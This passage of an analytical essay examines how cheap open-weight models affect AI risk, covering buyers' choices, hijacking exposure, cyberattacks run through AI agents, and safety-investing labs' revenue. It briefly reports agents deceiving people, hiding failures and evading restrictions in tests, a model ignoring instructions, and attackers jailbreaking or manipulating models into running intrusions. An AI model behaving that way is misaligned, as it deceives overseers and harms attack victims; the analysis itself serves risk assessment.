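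The lack of a reaction is only weak evidence that buyers ignore safety. The July attacks hit outsiders during internal tests, so customers lost nothing, and the choice rule implies that most of them would stay. OpenAI and Anthropic were also both involved in the incidents at almost the same time, so a worried customer had no obvious safer lab of similar quality to switch to. A serious leak of customers' own data from one lab would be a better test of whether buyers leave.

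Some buyers might keep using an AI assistant even after it leaks their data. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people whose data had leaked in the first round were more likely than others to use the assistant in the second. Selection may explain much of this difference, since only people who had used the assistant could suffer a leak, and they probably liked it more to begin with.

### Other reasons to stay with American labs

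Most companies still pay OpenAI or Anthropic. Quality, habit and concern about data explain much of this, so it is not clear evidence that buyers prefer safe developers.

The evidence is strongest that buyers choose models for quality. Menlo Ventures found that companies chose the best-performing models even when older ones became ten times cheaper. One respondent tried Meta's Llama and DeepSeek, then moved all of its work to closed models because the open ones couldn't match their performance. These findings date from mid-2025, however, and the best open models are now good enough for companies such as Harvey and Thomson Reuters.

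Ramp reports that growth in volume in August came from relatively cheap models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet, so many buyers who wanted lower bills switched to cheaper models from a lab they already used. This could mean that they trusted the lab, but it could equally mean that they already had a contract and instructions that worked. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 65 per cent of companies preferred established suppliers' AI products when available, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler procurement.

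The third explanation is that companies worry about where their data goes, because of legal requirements or customers' expectations. Menlo Ventures found that companies were reluctant to use the APIs of Chinese developers. Using an American host removes most of that problem, and NPR reports that many users of Chinese models do so to keep their data in the country. Nagle and Yue have met organisations that still believe a Chinese model can pass their requests to foreign agents even when it runs on local computers. Companies that avoid Chinese models for this reason are reacting to the model's nationality, so they might accept an American model with weaker safeguards, as xAI's growth suggests.

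As prices fall, customers who stay with Claude out of habit or for its quality will be open to a better and cheaper rival, whatever the rival's safety record. Customers who value safety would leave only for a much larger saving.

### Insurers and purchasing departments

A small company can't test models for resistance to hijacking, but an insurer or a large customer could demand evidence of that resistance on its behalf. In the email example, a fair premium for insurance against hijacking would be $10,000 a month with the safer model (0.5 per cent of $2 million) and $40,000 with the cheaper one. Even a buyer who knew nothing about AI security would see the $30,000 difference on a bill before anything went wrong and take it into account.

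Insurers can charge more for the use of riskier models only if they can tell which models are riskier, from test results or past claims. Past claims are of limited use when developers replace their models every few months. The policy would also cover only the policyholder's own losses and its liability to others. An insurer has no reason to charge more for a model that helps strangers write attack code if nobody can hold the policyholder responsible.

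Purchasing rules are also biased towards harms that the buyer bears. Gartner's *How to Evaluate LLMs Amid Disruptions Like DeepSeek* advises companies to check a model's accuracy, its relevance to their needs, and the safety and bias of its outputs, and to budget for governance, security and compliance as well as the API price. A buyer who followed this advice would notice some of the hidden costs of a cheap model. But because the safety check concerns outputs, the buyer could complete the whole list without asking whether the developer has a policy on severe risks.

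Large customers may be able to require outside audits or prompt notice of incidents. Ramp has heard from businesses familiar with OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts that the customer usually has the stronger negotiating position. But customers could also use that position to negotiate on price, and the choice rule suggests that most will prefer lower prices.

### When safeguards put buyers off

So far the argument has assumed that buyers see safeguards as a benefit or ignore them. For some buyers they are a cost. A strict model sometimes refuses legitimate requests, and the rule then needs another term:

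saving + cost of wrongful refusals avoided > loss in quality + value placed on the loss in safety

Suppose a biology company sends 10,000 requests a month, the safer model wrongly refuses 4 per cent of them, and each refusal wastes 15 minutes of a scientist's time at $60 an hour. The refusals cost $6,000 a month (400 × $15). If the company saw no other difference between the models, it would pay up to $6,000 more a month for the less guarded model.

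Refusals could realistically lead buyers in some professions to switch providers. RefusalBench found that refusals of biology research questions clustered by provider, so a researcher can avoid many of them by switching. Security specialists face a similar problem, because code that tests a system's defences looks much like code that attacks it. Refusals probably cause almost no trouble for Lindy, whose customers want help with meetings.

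Labs can make safeguards less inconvenient for customers without removing them. Anthropic did this by passing flagged Fable 5 requests to another model instead of refusing them. A lab can also check who its customers are and relax the filters for those with a good reason. Mythos 5 has the same list price as the more restricted Fable 5, so there is no sign that customers pay extra for looser filters, though Anthropic may have chosen not to charge extra for access it offered only to selected customers.

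People who intend harm value weak safeguards most. By FAR.AI's estimates, a criminal who needed a universal jailbreak would save about $14,000 by choosing Grok 4.5 over Claude Fable 5. That is far more than most people could save on tokens, so the criminal would choose Grok even if Claude were free.

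## What harm follows from the change in use

Criminals who choose a model for its weak safeguards are a tiny part of the market. Most of the work that moves to cheap models comes from companies like Lindy. The harm therefore depends on what can go wrong in ordinary work, and on whether ordinary customers make things easier for criminals. A simple sum covers the first part:

added harm = displaced use × (cheap model's harm per task − old model's harm per task) + new use × cheap model's harm per task

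The table shows the calculation for two invented companies. One uses a model to sort customer emails into folders, and the other runs an agent that can read files, change records and send messages. The agent's figures follow the earlier hijacking example, in which a hijacking causes a $2 million loss and has a monthly chance of 0.5 per cent on the old model and 2 per cent on the cheap one. The expected loss is spread over 10,000 tasks.

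| Invented monthly figures | Sorting emails | Agent with access to company systems |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced tasks | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
| New tasks | 5,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Harm per 1,000 tasks, old model | $0.04 | $1,000 |
| Harm per 1,000 tasks, cheap model | $0.06 | $4,000 |
| Added harm from displaced tasks | $200 | $30,000 |
| Added harm from new tasks | $300 | $20,000 |
| Total added harm | $500 | $50,000 |

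The email company moves a thousand times as many tasks but adds a hundredth as much harm. If each email is 1,000 tokens long, moving from Claude Sonnet 5.5 to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would save the company about $18,500 a month in input costs for those emails alone.

The calculation counts all the harm the cheap model causes in new use, so even a cheap model as safe as Claude would add some harm by doing more work. This overstates the added harm where a person did the work before, because people also misfile emails and fall for scams. If the cheap model is safer than the one it replaces, as GLM-5.2 might be for a company leaving Grok, moving existing tasks to it reduces harm.

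### Ordinary customers and attackers

Neither company in the table wants help with a crime, so their moves have almost no direct effect on misuse. Lindy's staff would not have asked Claude for attack code, so they lost nothing by leaving a model that would have refused to write it.

People who intend harm need a model that is capable enough and won't stop them. In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described one such person, a Chinese-speaking hacker who had set up several models, including Qwen and DeepSeek, as well as Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. According to *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, by RSOC, a security centre at the University of Texas, OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused the hacker's requests and that the company had eventually disabled a linked account. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably led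 the hacker to use DeepSeek for the attacks.

This hacker moved from American models to a cheap Chinese one, DeepSeek, probably because the American models refused the hacker's requests rather than because of price. Cybersecurity Dive reports that DeepSeek searched for targets and started attacks without human help, but that its attempt to exploit a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, failed. The confirmed damage came from attacks that the hacker carried out by hand.

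Price matters more to attackers when agents do the work. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a China-linked group that ran its attacks with ARTEX, software that gives a language model hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several agents. The group ran ARTEX mostly on DeepSeek. In 11 days the group targeted more than 200 organisations, and CrowdStrike confirmed intrusions at nine of them, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

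In one intrusion, the planning agents processed about 1.4 billion input tokens. At list prices for new input, that would cost $210 on V4.1 Flash and $5,600 on Claude Opus 5.5, so $10,000 would pay for 47 such intrusions with Flash but only one with Opus. If nearly all of the input was repeated text, which is billed at a lower rate, the costs would be closer to $4 and $280. A government can afford either model, but a small extortion gang might attack far fewer victims if it had to pay for Opus.

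Low prices can therefore increase misuse directly. But the attackers would pay the same price for DeepSeek if Lindy had stayed with Claude, so this harm doesn't come from ordinary customers switching.

Some attackers don't pay list prices. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes groups that register accounts automatically, exploit free trials and pool accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models, which also limits the effect of a ban on any one account. In February 2026 Google also reported that Xanthorox, an underground criminal service that claimed to have its own model, relied on jailbroken commercial ones. Attackers would have little reason to go to this trouble if they cared only about weak safeguards.

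### Which misuse becomes known

Investigators have documented misuse of both closed and open-weight models. Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) found that attackers manipulated Claude into doing 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a spying operation, while people approved the main steps.

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills who used at least two commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. AWS doesn't name the models. Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leverage DeepSeek and Claude to Attack FortiGate Devices Worldwide* (2026) names DeepSeek and Claude as models used in what appears to be the same campaign.

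Attackers also used Claude Code and DeepSeek V4 Pro together in a campaign that the security company Hunt.io discovered in June 2026, so Claude's safeguards evidently didn't stop them from using it. According to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026), they used the tools to rework attack code and write phishing pages, and stole data from a government system in Thailand.

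| Case | Models | What gave investigators their evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spying operation, November 2025 | Claude | Anthropic's own data on requests to Claude |
| Firewall break-ins, February 2026 | At least two commercial models | Files the attacker left on a public server |
| Government and financial targets, June 2026 | Claude Code and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Logs on 13 servers in Hong Kong |
| Unit 42's hacker, July 2026 | Mainly DeepSeek | The AI agent put its own files online |
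| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | Mainly DeepSeek | The attackers' server exposed its transcripts at times |

In each case known to involve DeepSeek, the evidence came from the attackers' own servers. Only in the first case did it come from a developer monitoring its own service. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) describes the exposed transcripts. An attacker who ran DeepSeek on private computers and secured them properly might never appear in a table like this one. Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne says in Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations* that capable Chinese open-weight models are "running well beyond anyone's oversight".

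Counts of known cases are therefore biased. Suppose attackers misuse closed models 100 times and the developers catch half of the cases. Suppose attackers also misuse open models 400 times and investigators learn of 5 per cent. The public record would contain 50 closed cases and 20 open ones. Closed models would look more than twice as dangerous, although open models accounted for four-fifths of the misuse.

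Those detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Even when investigators find an attack, they may not be able to tell which model the attacker used. Google's researchers found criminals planning to exploit a flaw that the software's maker didn't know about. The researchers were highly confident that an AI model had helped, and didn't think it was Gemini, but they didn't identify the model. CrowdStrike couldn't identify the second model that Vapor Panda used. Security companies also sell protection against the attacks they report. Bot Mutiny notes that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the press coverage it draws on cites confirmation from a victim or a government.

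The number of attacks seems to be rising. Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated Chinese groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI. CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that it saw about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 by late October, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). Some of that rise may reflect investigators getting better at recognising such attacks. If the rest is real, much of it is new use, meaning attacks that nobody would have had time to carry out by hand. The figures can't show how much of the rise is due to low prices, because the attackers got better models and weak safeguards at the same time.

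### How far open models lag behind

The damage an attacker can do also depends on how capable the best model with weak safeguards is. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains the method.

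AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on company networks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and because a model that knows enough about hacking can still get stuck if it plans badly over many steps.

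Measuring the gap in months can make it look smaller than it is. GPT-5.5 was only about two months older than GLM-5.2, but CAISI found that it solved 71 per cent of a set of difficult hacking puzzles with its outer safeguards off, while GLM-5.2 solved 39 per cent. AISI says its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April.

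The next open model, GLM-5.3, was released in August and improved. NIST put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 simulated cyberattacks at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

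Anthropic reported a much smaller gap in its tests, where GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos in 14 per cent. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so an independent repeat of the test would be useful.

A shorter lag between closed and open models makes safeguards on closed models less useful. If a closed model gains a dangerous hacking ability in January, its developer can restrict that ability and defenders can prepare. By AISI's estimate, an open model would have a similar ability between May and August. An attacker could then use the open model even if no business did, since an attacker needs only one copy.

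Cheap models also let attackers try more often. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' list prices. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could have bought 71 runs with V4 Pro, though DeepSeek has since more than doubled that model's output price. Extra attempts help when a model fails through bad luck, but much less when it keeps getting stuck at the same step, and V4 Pro did not get as far as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

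The evidence about open models is weaker in biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AI models now outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in experiments. It also says that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones in general ability. GLM-5.2, an open model, answers sensitive questions, though CAISI didn't check the answers. Together, these findings suggest that some open models could help someone plan a biological attack, but an attacker would still need materials and practical skill.

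Price hardly matters in this case. A hundred long answers from Claude Opus 5.5, at 5,000 tokens each, would cost only $10 in output tokens.

### What popularity adds

Ordinary customers could still increase misuse indirectly if their payments fund better open models. So far they have funded little of DeepSeek's growth. Its revenue of 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026 was about 4 per cent of what it spent on AI infrastructure. Customers who use its models through other hosts may pay DeepSeek nothing.

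Popularity may matter more to investors. CAISI reports that Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion at its stock market listing in January to $65 billion in July, although its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million. Investors were evidently betting on future business, and user growth makes that business look more likely. Moonshot's revenue-sharing deal with Amazon also ties its income more closely to use. If the extra money brought each dangerous ability to open models one month sooner, defenders would lose one of their four to seven months to prepare. That could be a serious harm, but no one has measured how much ordinary use speeds up releases.

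Popular models may also spread tools and know-how to attackers. The hacking framework ARTEX spread quickly, but it comes from people interested in hacking, not from companies that use AI to sort email. Extortion gangs have used it since late August. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that its developer withdrew the code in October because of misuse, but that copies still circulate, including a commercial edition. ARTEX's documentation suggests that it also works with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so attackers could keep much of what they have learned if DeepSeek disappeared.

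Ordinary demand probably helps attackers more by attracting hosts, since each new one may be less careful than the rest about checking its customers.

The most direct harm from the shift is that more products run on models that are easier to hijack. Widespread use of the same model adds to the problem, because an attacker who finds an attack that works on a popular DeepSeek model can try it on every product built on that model. In the hijacking contest that CAISI helped to analyse, some families of attacks worked across many situations and models. Products built on Claude share this risk, but a working attack would be harder to find.

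The evidence for this route comes mostly from tests. In September, Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions. It found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control, as some American companies' agents have. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the testers told it not to. A company that checked only whether the code worked would miss this.

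Attacks on companies' AI systems have often targeted the software around the model. Google describes malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI agent, and an attack on LiteLLM, a program that connects a company's software to models from many developers. The LiteLLM attack could have exposed the keys that customers use to pay for models. Such attacks hurt users of Claude and DeepSeek alike, but a company that switches among many models to save money is more likely to need a program like LiteLLM.

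There seems to be no well-documented public case of a company suffering a serious loss because its cheap model failed to resist an attack that a more expensive one would have stopped. This is only slightly reassuring, because companies seldom publish details of breaches, and a victim would have to replay the attack on another model to know whether that model would have resisted it. Hijacking is still the harm most likely to grow as cheap models gain customers, because each new agent with access to email or company files gives attackers another target.

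### Cheap models for defenders

Cheap and open models also prevent some harm. For example, AISI uses open weights for some safety research that it could not do through a closed model's API.

Low prices help defenders for the same reason they help attackers. On the hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid an average of $12.50 per task with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A hospital with $100 to spend on looking for weaknesses in its own systems could run eight such tasks with Opus 4.5 or about 357 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Unlike an attacker, the hospital would still need someone to fix the weaknesses the model found.

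Closed models help defenders too. Google says its Big Sleep agent helped it find a software flaw that attackers were about to use, and its CodeMender tool repairs flaws automatically. If only large companies could afford such tools, small organisations would be easier targets. AWS found that the firewall attacker it studied moved on from well-defended targets to less protected ones.

The attacks so far have also exploited weaknesses that defenders know how to fix. The firewalls in the AWS case had weak passwords and no second login step. The security company Kaspersky, which studied a separate campaign against schools and universities, concluded that AI hadn't yet made intrusions fundamentally harder to detect, because the agents use familiar techniques. Their speed is a bigger problem. Once inside, the agent in that campaign moved between machines, stole passwords and copied a database in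 less than an hour.

Some of the necessary work doesn't require AI. Vapor Panda got into a Greek government body's email with keys from 2022 that the organisation had probably never changed.

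## What safety-investing labs lose in revenue

A company that switches from Claude to a rival's model can make people less safe even if the new model never does anything dangerous. Anthropic loses revenue that helps pay for its evaluations, safeguards and safety research, and some of that money may go to a developer that does less of this work.

The argument multiplies four quantities:

harm from lost revenue = revenue lost × fall in the lab's budget per dollar lost × share of that fall that comes out of safety work × harm that a dollar of safety work would have prevented

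Nobody seems to have measured any of them. The labs' accounts put rough limits on the first three.

### The size of the businesses

Anthropic published detailed accounts in autumn 2026, before its initial public offering. Its revenue from July to September was $16.956 billion, up from $1.382 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Those quarterly figures were unaudited.

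OpenAI is still private, so its revenue figures come from the press. CNBC put OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year) at $40 billion in August, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *Tenfold growth* (2026, in Chinese). In late September, Axios reported a figure near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources.

| Developer | Period | Revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
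| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $16,956 million | Company filing, unaudited |
| OpenAI | January–March 2026 | $5,700 million | Press report |
| Z.ai | 2025 | $105 million | CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 |
| DeepSeek | January–July 2026 | $71 million (475 million yuan) | Two unnamed people |

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earned as much revenue in about nine hours as DeepSeek did in seven months. DeepSeek may be catching up faster than this comparison suggests. The Standard cites an earlier report that DeepSeek's annualised revenue had reached $400 million to $500 million. If so, one month at that pace would bring in roughly half the seven-month total.

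MiniMax says its annual recurring revenue rose by 500 per cent, according to TMTPost's *Burning cash as revenue grows* (2026, in Chinese), but a growth rate doesn't show how large the business is.

### Why many tokens bring in little money

Sacra estimates that DeepSeek's V4 Flash processed about 3 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter in summer 2026. Before it raised prices in August, DeepSeek charged 1 yuan per million new input tokens. At that rate, 3 trillion tokens a day would bring in 3 million yuan, or about $450,000. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter averaged $184 million a day.

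Even $450,000 is probably too high. Output tokens cost 2 yuan per million but repeated input only 0.02 yuan, and agents mostly send repeated input. DeepSeek also shares this business with other hosts of its model, which may pay it nothing.

The table shows a company that used to pay Anthropic $100,000 a month and now pays $10,000 for a cheaper open-weight model. The last row uses 30 per cent, the most Moonshot sought from American cloud companies for Kimi K3.

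| Who runs the cheap model | Anthropic loses | The new developer receives | The host keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | $100,000 | $10,000 | – |
| An independent host | $100,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| A host that shares 30 per cent | $100,000 | $3,000 | $7,000 |

The customer keeps the other $90,000 in every case, so the less careful developer gains at most a tenth of what Anthropic loses, and often nothing. If this shift in revenue does harm, most of the harm must come from work that Anthropic can no longer afford.

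### Growth, and what growth might have been

Customers do not appear to be leaving Anthropic. Rijo reports that its net revenue retention was about 900 per cent in September, which means that existing customers were spending, on average, about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. By the end of October, Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $81 billion, $10 billion more than a month before, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

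But Anthropic could have lost revenue to the cheap models even while it grew. The loss is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned if they didn't exist. If it would have made $18 billion in the third quarter without them, they cost it about $1 billion, even though its revenue rose by 47 per cent from the quarter before.

OpenRouter's finances allow a rough estimate of one part of that alternative, which nobody can observe. Sacra estimates that OpenRouter's own revenue was running at $140 million a year in July. With a fee of about 5 per cent, its customers must have been spending about $2.8 billion a year on models. Chinese models handled about half of the tokens. If the other models cost eight times as much per token, close to the recent ratio on Vercel's gateway, running the Chinese models' share of tokens on them would have cost about $2.5 billion a year.

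American labs lose revenue only on work that would otherwise have gone to them. If a quarter of that work would have, they lost about $620 million a year between them, less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue alone. The one-quarter share is an assumption, and it may be too low for the months since July. The estimate also omits other routers, self-hosting and direct sales by Chinese developers. The true loss could easily be several times larger and still be hard to detect in Anthropic's accounts.

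Anthropic's growth slowed from about 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Competition from cheap models is one possible cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mainly blames a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with those of OpenAI and others. He notes that people disliked several versions of Opus, and mentions claims that AI use dips in the summer. On this account, much of the lost growth went to another lab that invests in safety.

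The third-quarter operating loss of $567 million is even weaker evidence. Anthropic attributed it mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which a company losing customers would not normally need, and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations.

### Lost pricing power

Cheap models can also reduce a lab's income from the customers it keeps, by making it harder to charge high prices. Ramp argued in its letter on June's data that OpenAI and Anthropic were not cutting prices broadly, as they probably would be if they were losing much business. OpenAI made its large price cuts to Luna and Terra at the end of July. Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20 per cent in September, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

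A price cut applies to every customer, so it can reduce revenue by more than losing some customers would. If Opus brought in $40 billion a year before the cut and customers used no more of it afterwards, Anthropic would lose $8 billion a year. If customers used 19 per cent more, as Lisk's average estimate implies, the loss would shrink to about $2 billion. That is three times the $620 million estimated for work lost through OpenRouter, and Anthropic would also have to pay for the additional computing.

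It is hard to tell how much of Anthropic's price cut was due to cheaper rivals. Anthropic told investors that Opus 5.5 reduced the cost of a task by about 40 per cent through a lower price and better efficiency, "while preserving our margins". A lab whose costs fall may cut prices to win more business even without Chinese competitors, and Anthropic also competes with OpenAI. Without any rivals, though, Anthropic could have kept more of the saving.

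Buyers' response to Fable 5 shows the limit on prices more directly. Nolan reports Ramp's finding that Fable 5 made up 6 per cent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 per cent of their spending on its models. A Fable token therefore brought in about twice as much as a token from Anthropic's other models:

(11.4 ÷ 88.6) ÷ (6 ÷ 94) ≈ 2.0

GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about half as much as Fable, made up 25 per cent of OpenAI's tokens and 23 per cent of spending on OpenAI's models. Kharazian concludes that Fable had reached the limit of what the market would pay, because businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough.

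However, the cheaper model was usually another of Anthropic's, which accounted for 94 per cent of the tokens these businesses bought from the company. Some customers may also have avoided Fable for reasons other than price, such as the data-retention issues Mowshowitz mentions. The figures show that Anthropic can't charge most customers much more for its best model, but they would look similar if its only competitor were OpenAI.

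Open models may put more pressure on expensive models from now on. TechCentral.ie reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Opus 5.5, and that Anthropic warned investors that the differences between advanced models might narrow. It also cites an estimate by Morningstar, an investment research firm, that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by 97 per cent since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents. But Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan thinks that even a 90 per cent price cut wouldn't reduce total spending on AI if use keeps growing at its current pace.

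### From lost revenue to lost safety work

When a customer leaves, the lab also stops paying to serve that customer. According to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026, and 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. That 85 per cent margin is far above the 63 per cent gross margin Anthropic reportedly expected for the year, perhaps because the forecast counted more costs. DeepSeek reportedly earns a margin close to 85 per cent on its API.

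Losing a customer may cost Anthropic even less while it is short of computing power. The company says demand has consistently exceeded what it could supply. If other customers are waiting, one can replace the customer who left. If not, Anthropic can rent less short-term capacity, which is expensive, or give the freed chips to its researchers.

This protection may not last. Rijo puts Anthropic's commitments for computing and related purchases at about $895 billion. As those computers arrive, losing a customer is more likely to leave Anthropic paying for chips it isn't using. A lab that can't reduce those bills must save elsewhere, and it could cut safety research that earns no revenue.

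Investors can delay that choice. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, and in November it sold $107.3 billion of shares. With that much money, Anthropic doesn't have to close a safety project because of one month's disappointing revenue.

But losing customers can reduce a lab's budget through the stock market as well as through sales, because investors also pay for revenue. At a value of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic was worth about $18.50 per dollar of annualised revenue, and it sold shares amounting to about 7 per cent of the company. If its value had moved in proportion to revenue, each dollar less of annual revenue would have reduced the proceeds of the sale by about $1.30.

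#### The share that goes to safety

The only measured share of a lab's research computing power that goes to safety comes from Anthropic. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that safety work used about 6 per cent of the company's computing power for AI research in a sample week in July. The share was 12 per cent for research done by AI. Anthropic calls these numbers conservative because it classed work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work.

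In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use. If 6 per cent of that went to safety, safety computing cost about $360 million, or 2 per cent of revenue. Safety staff would add to this cost. Anthropic spent $4.8 billion on personnel in the first nine months of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, but that total doesn't separate safety staff from the rest. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computing, so safety's share of staff could be higher than 6 per cent.

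An average share also doesn't show what a lab would cut. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. In a bad year, it might protect its safety work, or it might protect only the safeguards that customers and regulators can see, such as classifiers, and cut research on problems that could take a decade to appear.

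#### One customer's effect

The next table shows the $100,000 customer at each step. The 66 per cent is Tom's Hardware's estimate, but the other two percentages are invented.

| Step | Assumption | Dollars a month |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost | Customer leaves | 100,000 |
| Money lost after other costs fall | 66 per cent of revenue | 66,000 |
| Cut in the lab's budget | Half; investors' money covers the rest | 33,000 |
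| Safety spending lost | 5 per cent of the cut | 1,650 |

In the earlier example, a company with the same bill moved its email assistant to a model that was easier to hijack, which added $80,000 a month in expected harm to the company and to strangers. Losing $1,650 in safety spending would do as much harm only if each dollar would have prevented about $48 of damage.

If a lab loses revenue and cuts safety research as a result, the harm depends mainly on how useful that research would have been, which can't be determined from the lab's accounts. A $1 billion programme that lowered the chance of a $30 trillion disaster by 0.2 percentage points would prevent $60 of expected damage per dollar spent. A programme that mostly repeated what METR or the UK's AI Security Institute already does might prevent almost none.

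### Whether less revenue would slow a dangerous race

Some people who worry about AI might welcome the lost revenue. If the main danger is that labs build more capable systems faster than anyone learns to control them, revenue funds the research that creates the danger as well as the safety work. By Anthropic's figures, cutting $100 from its research computing would remove about $6 of safety work and $94 of other research. The cut would do more harm than good only if a dollar of safety work did at least 16 times as much good as a dollar of the other research did harm. The $94 includes work that serves both safety and other purposes, so the true threshold is lower.

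Anthropic's plans give this view some support. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as a plan for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, and says the company claims it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Rijo reports that Anthropic warns in the amended filing that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI.

Lost revenue is a poor way to slow an AI race, however. It would work only if it reduced spending at all the leading labs and their investors didn't make up the difference. If only Anthropic lost revenue, OpenAI and Google could carry on, and Anthropic's revised safety policy no longer requires it to pause when it lacks a significant lead.

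Cheaper rivals could push leading labs to release models faster. TechCentral.ie reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If open models soon match each release at a lower price, a lab can charge high prices for only a few months and has more reason to release its next model quickly. Anthropic also told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors that don't adopt similar ones, which gives it a reason to weaken them.

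A lab can also slow capability research without giving up revenue. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates this with two invented labs, only one of which is slowing down. That lab puts 20 per cent of its computing power into capability research, compared with 66 per cent at the other, and uses 51 per cent to serve customers. It could sell more to companies like Lindy while doing less to advance the frontier. A fall in revenue, by contrast, shrinks a lab's budget without determining which research stops.

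### Which customers matter for each route

When a customer switches to a developer with weaker safety practices, the harm from the revenue that safety-investing labs lose depends on how much the customer spends, but the harm from use depends on what the customer can do with the model.

| Switch | Revenue lost by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Effect on harm through use |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters moves document review from Claude to a Qwen-based model | Possibly large | Probably small |
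| Lindy moves most of its assistant's work from Claude and Gemini to DeepSeek | Small for companies of their size | Probably more risk of hijacking |
| A hacker refused by OpenAI turns to DeepSeek | Almost none | Possibly severe |
| A company replaces Grok with GLM-5.2 | None | Possibly lower |

About 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million in the year to September, according to Rijo. If one of them moved its document review to a cheap model, Anthropic would lose more revenue than it does when thousands of small customers leave. The switch would have almost no effect on misuse.

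Attackers are at the other extreme. Even at full price, the input for the Vapor Panda intrusion would have brought Anthropic only about $5,600, which it earns in less than three seconds. Anthropic therefore loses almost no revenue when such a customer leaves, and would gain little by winning the customer back.

Large companies that run agents matter for both routes. They buy so many tokens that a lab's revenue drops noticeably when they leave, and a hijacked agent inside their systems can do serious damage.

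## Cheaper models and open weights from the frontier labs

When Lindy left Claude in June 2026, Anthropic's small model, Haiku 4.5, cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. On 7 October Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 and $0.50, slightly less than DeepSeek's own off-peak price for V4.1 Flash.

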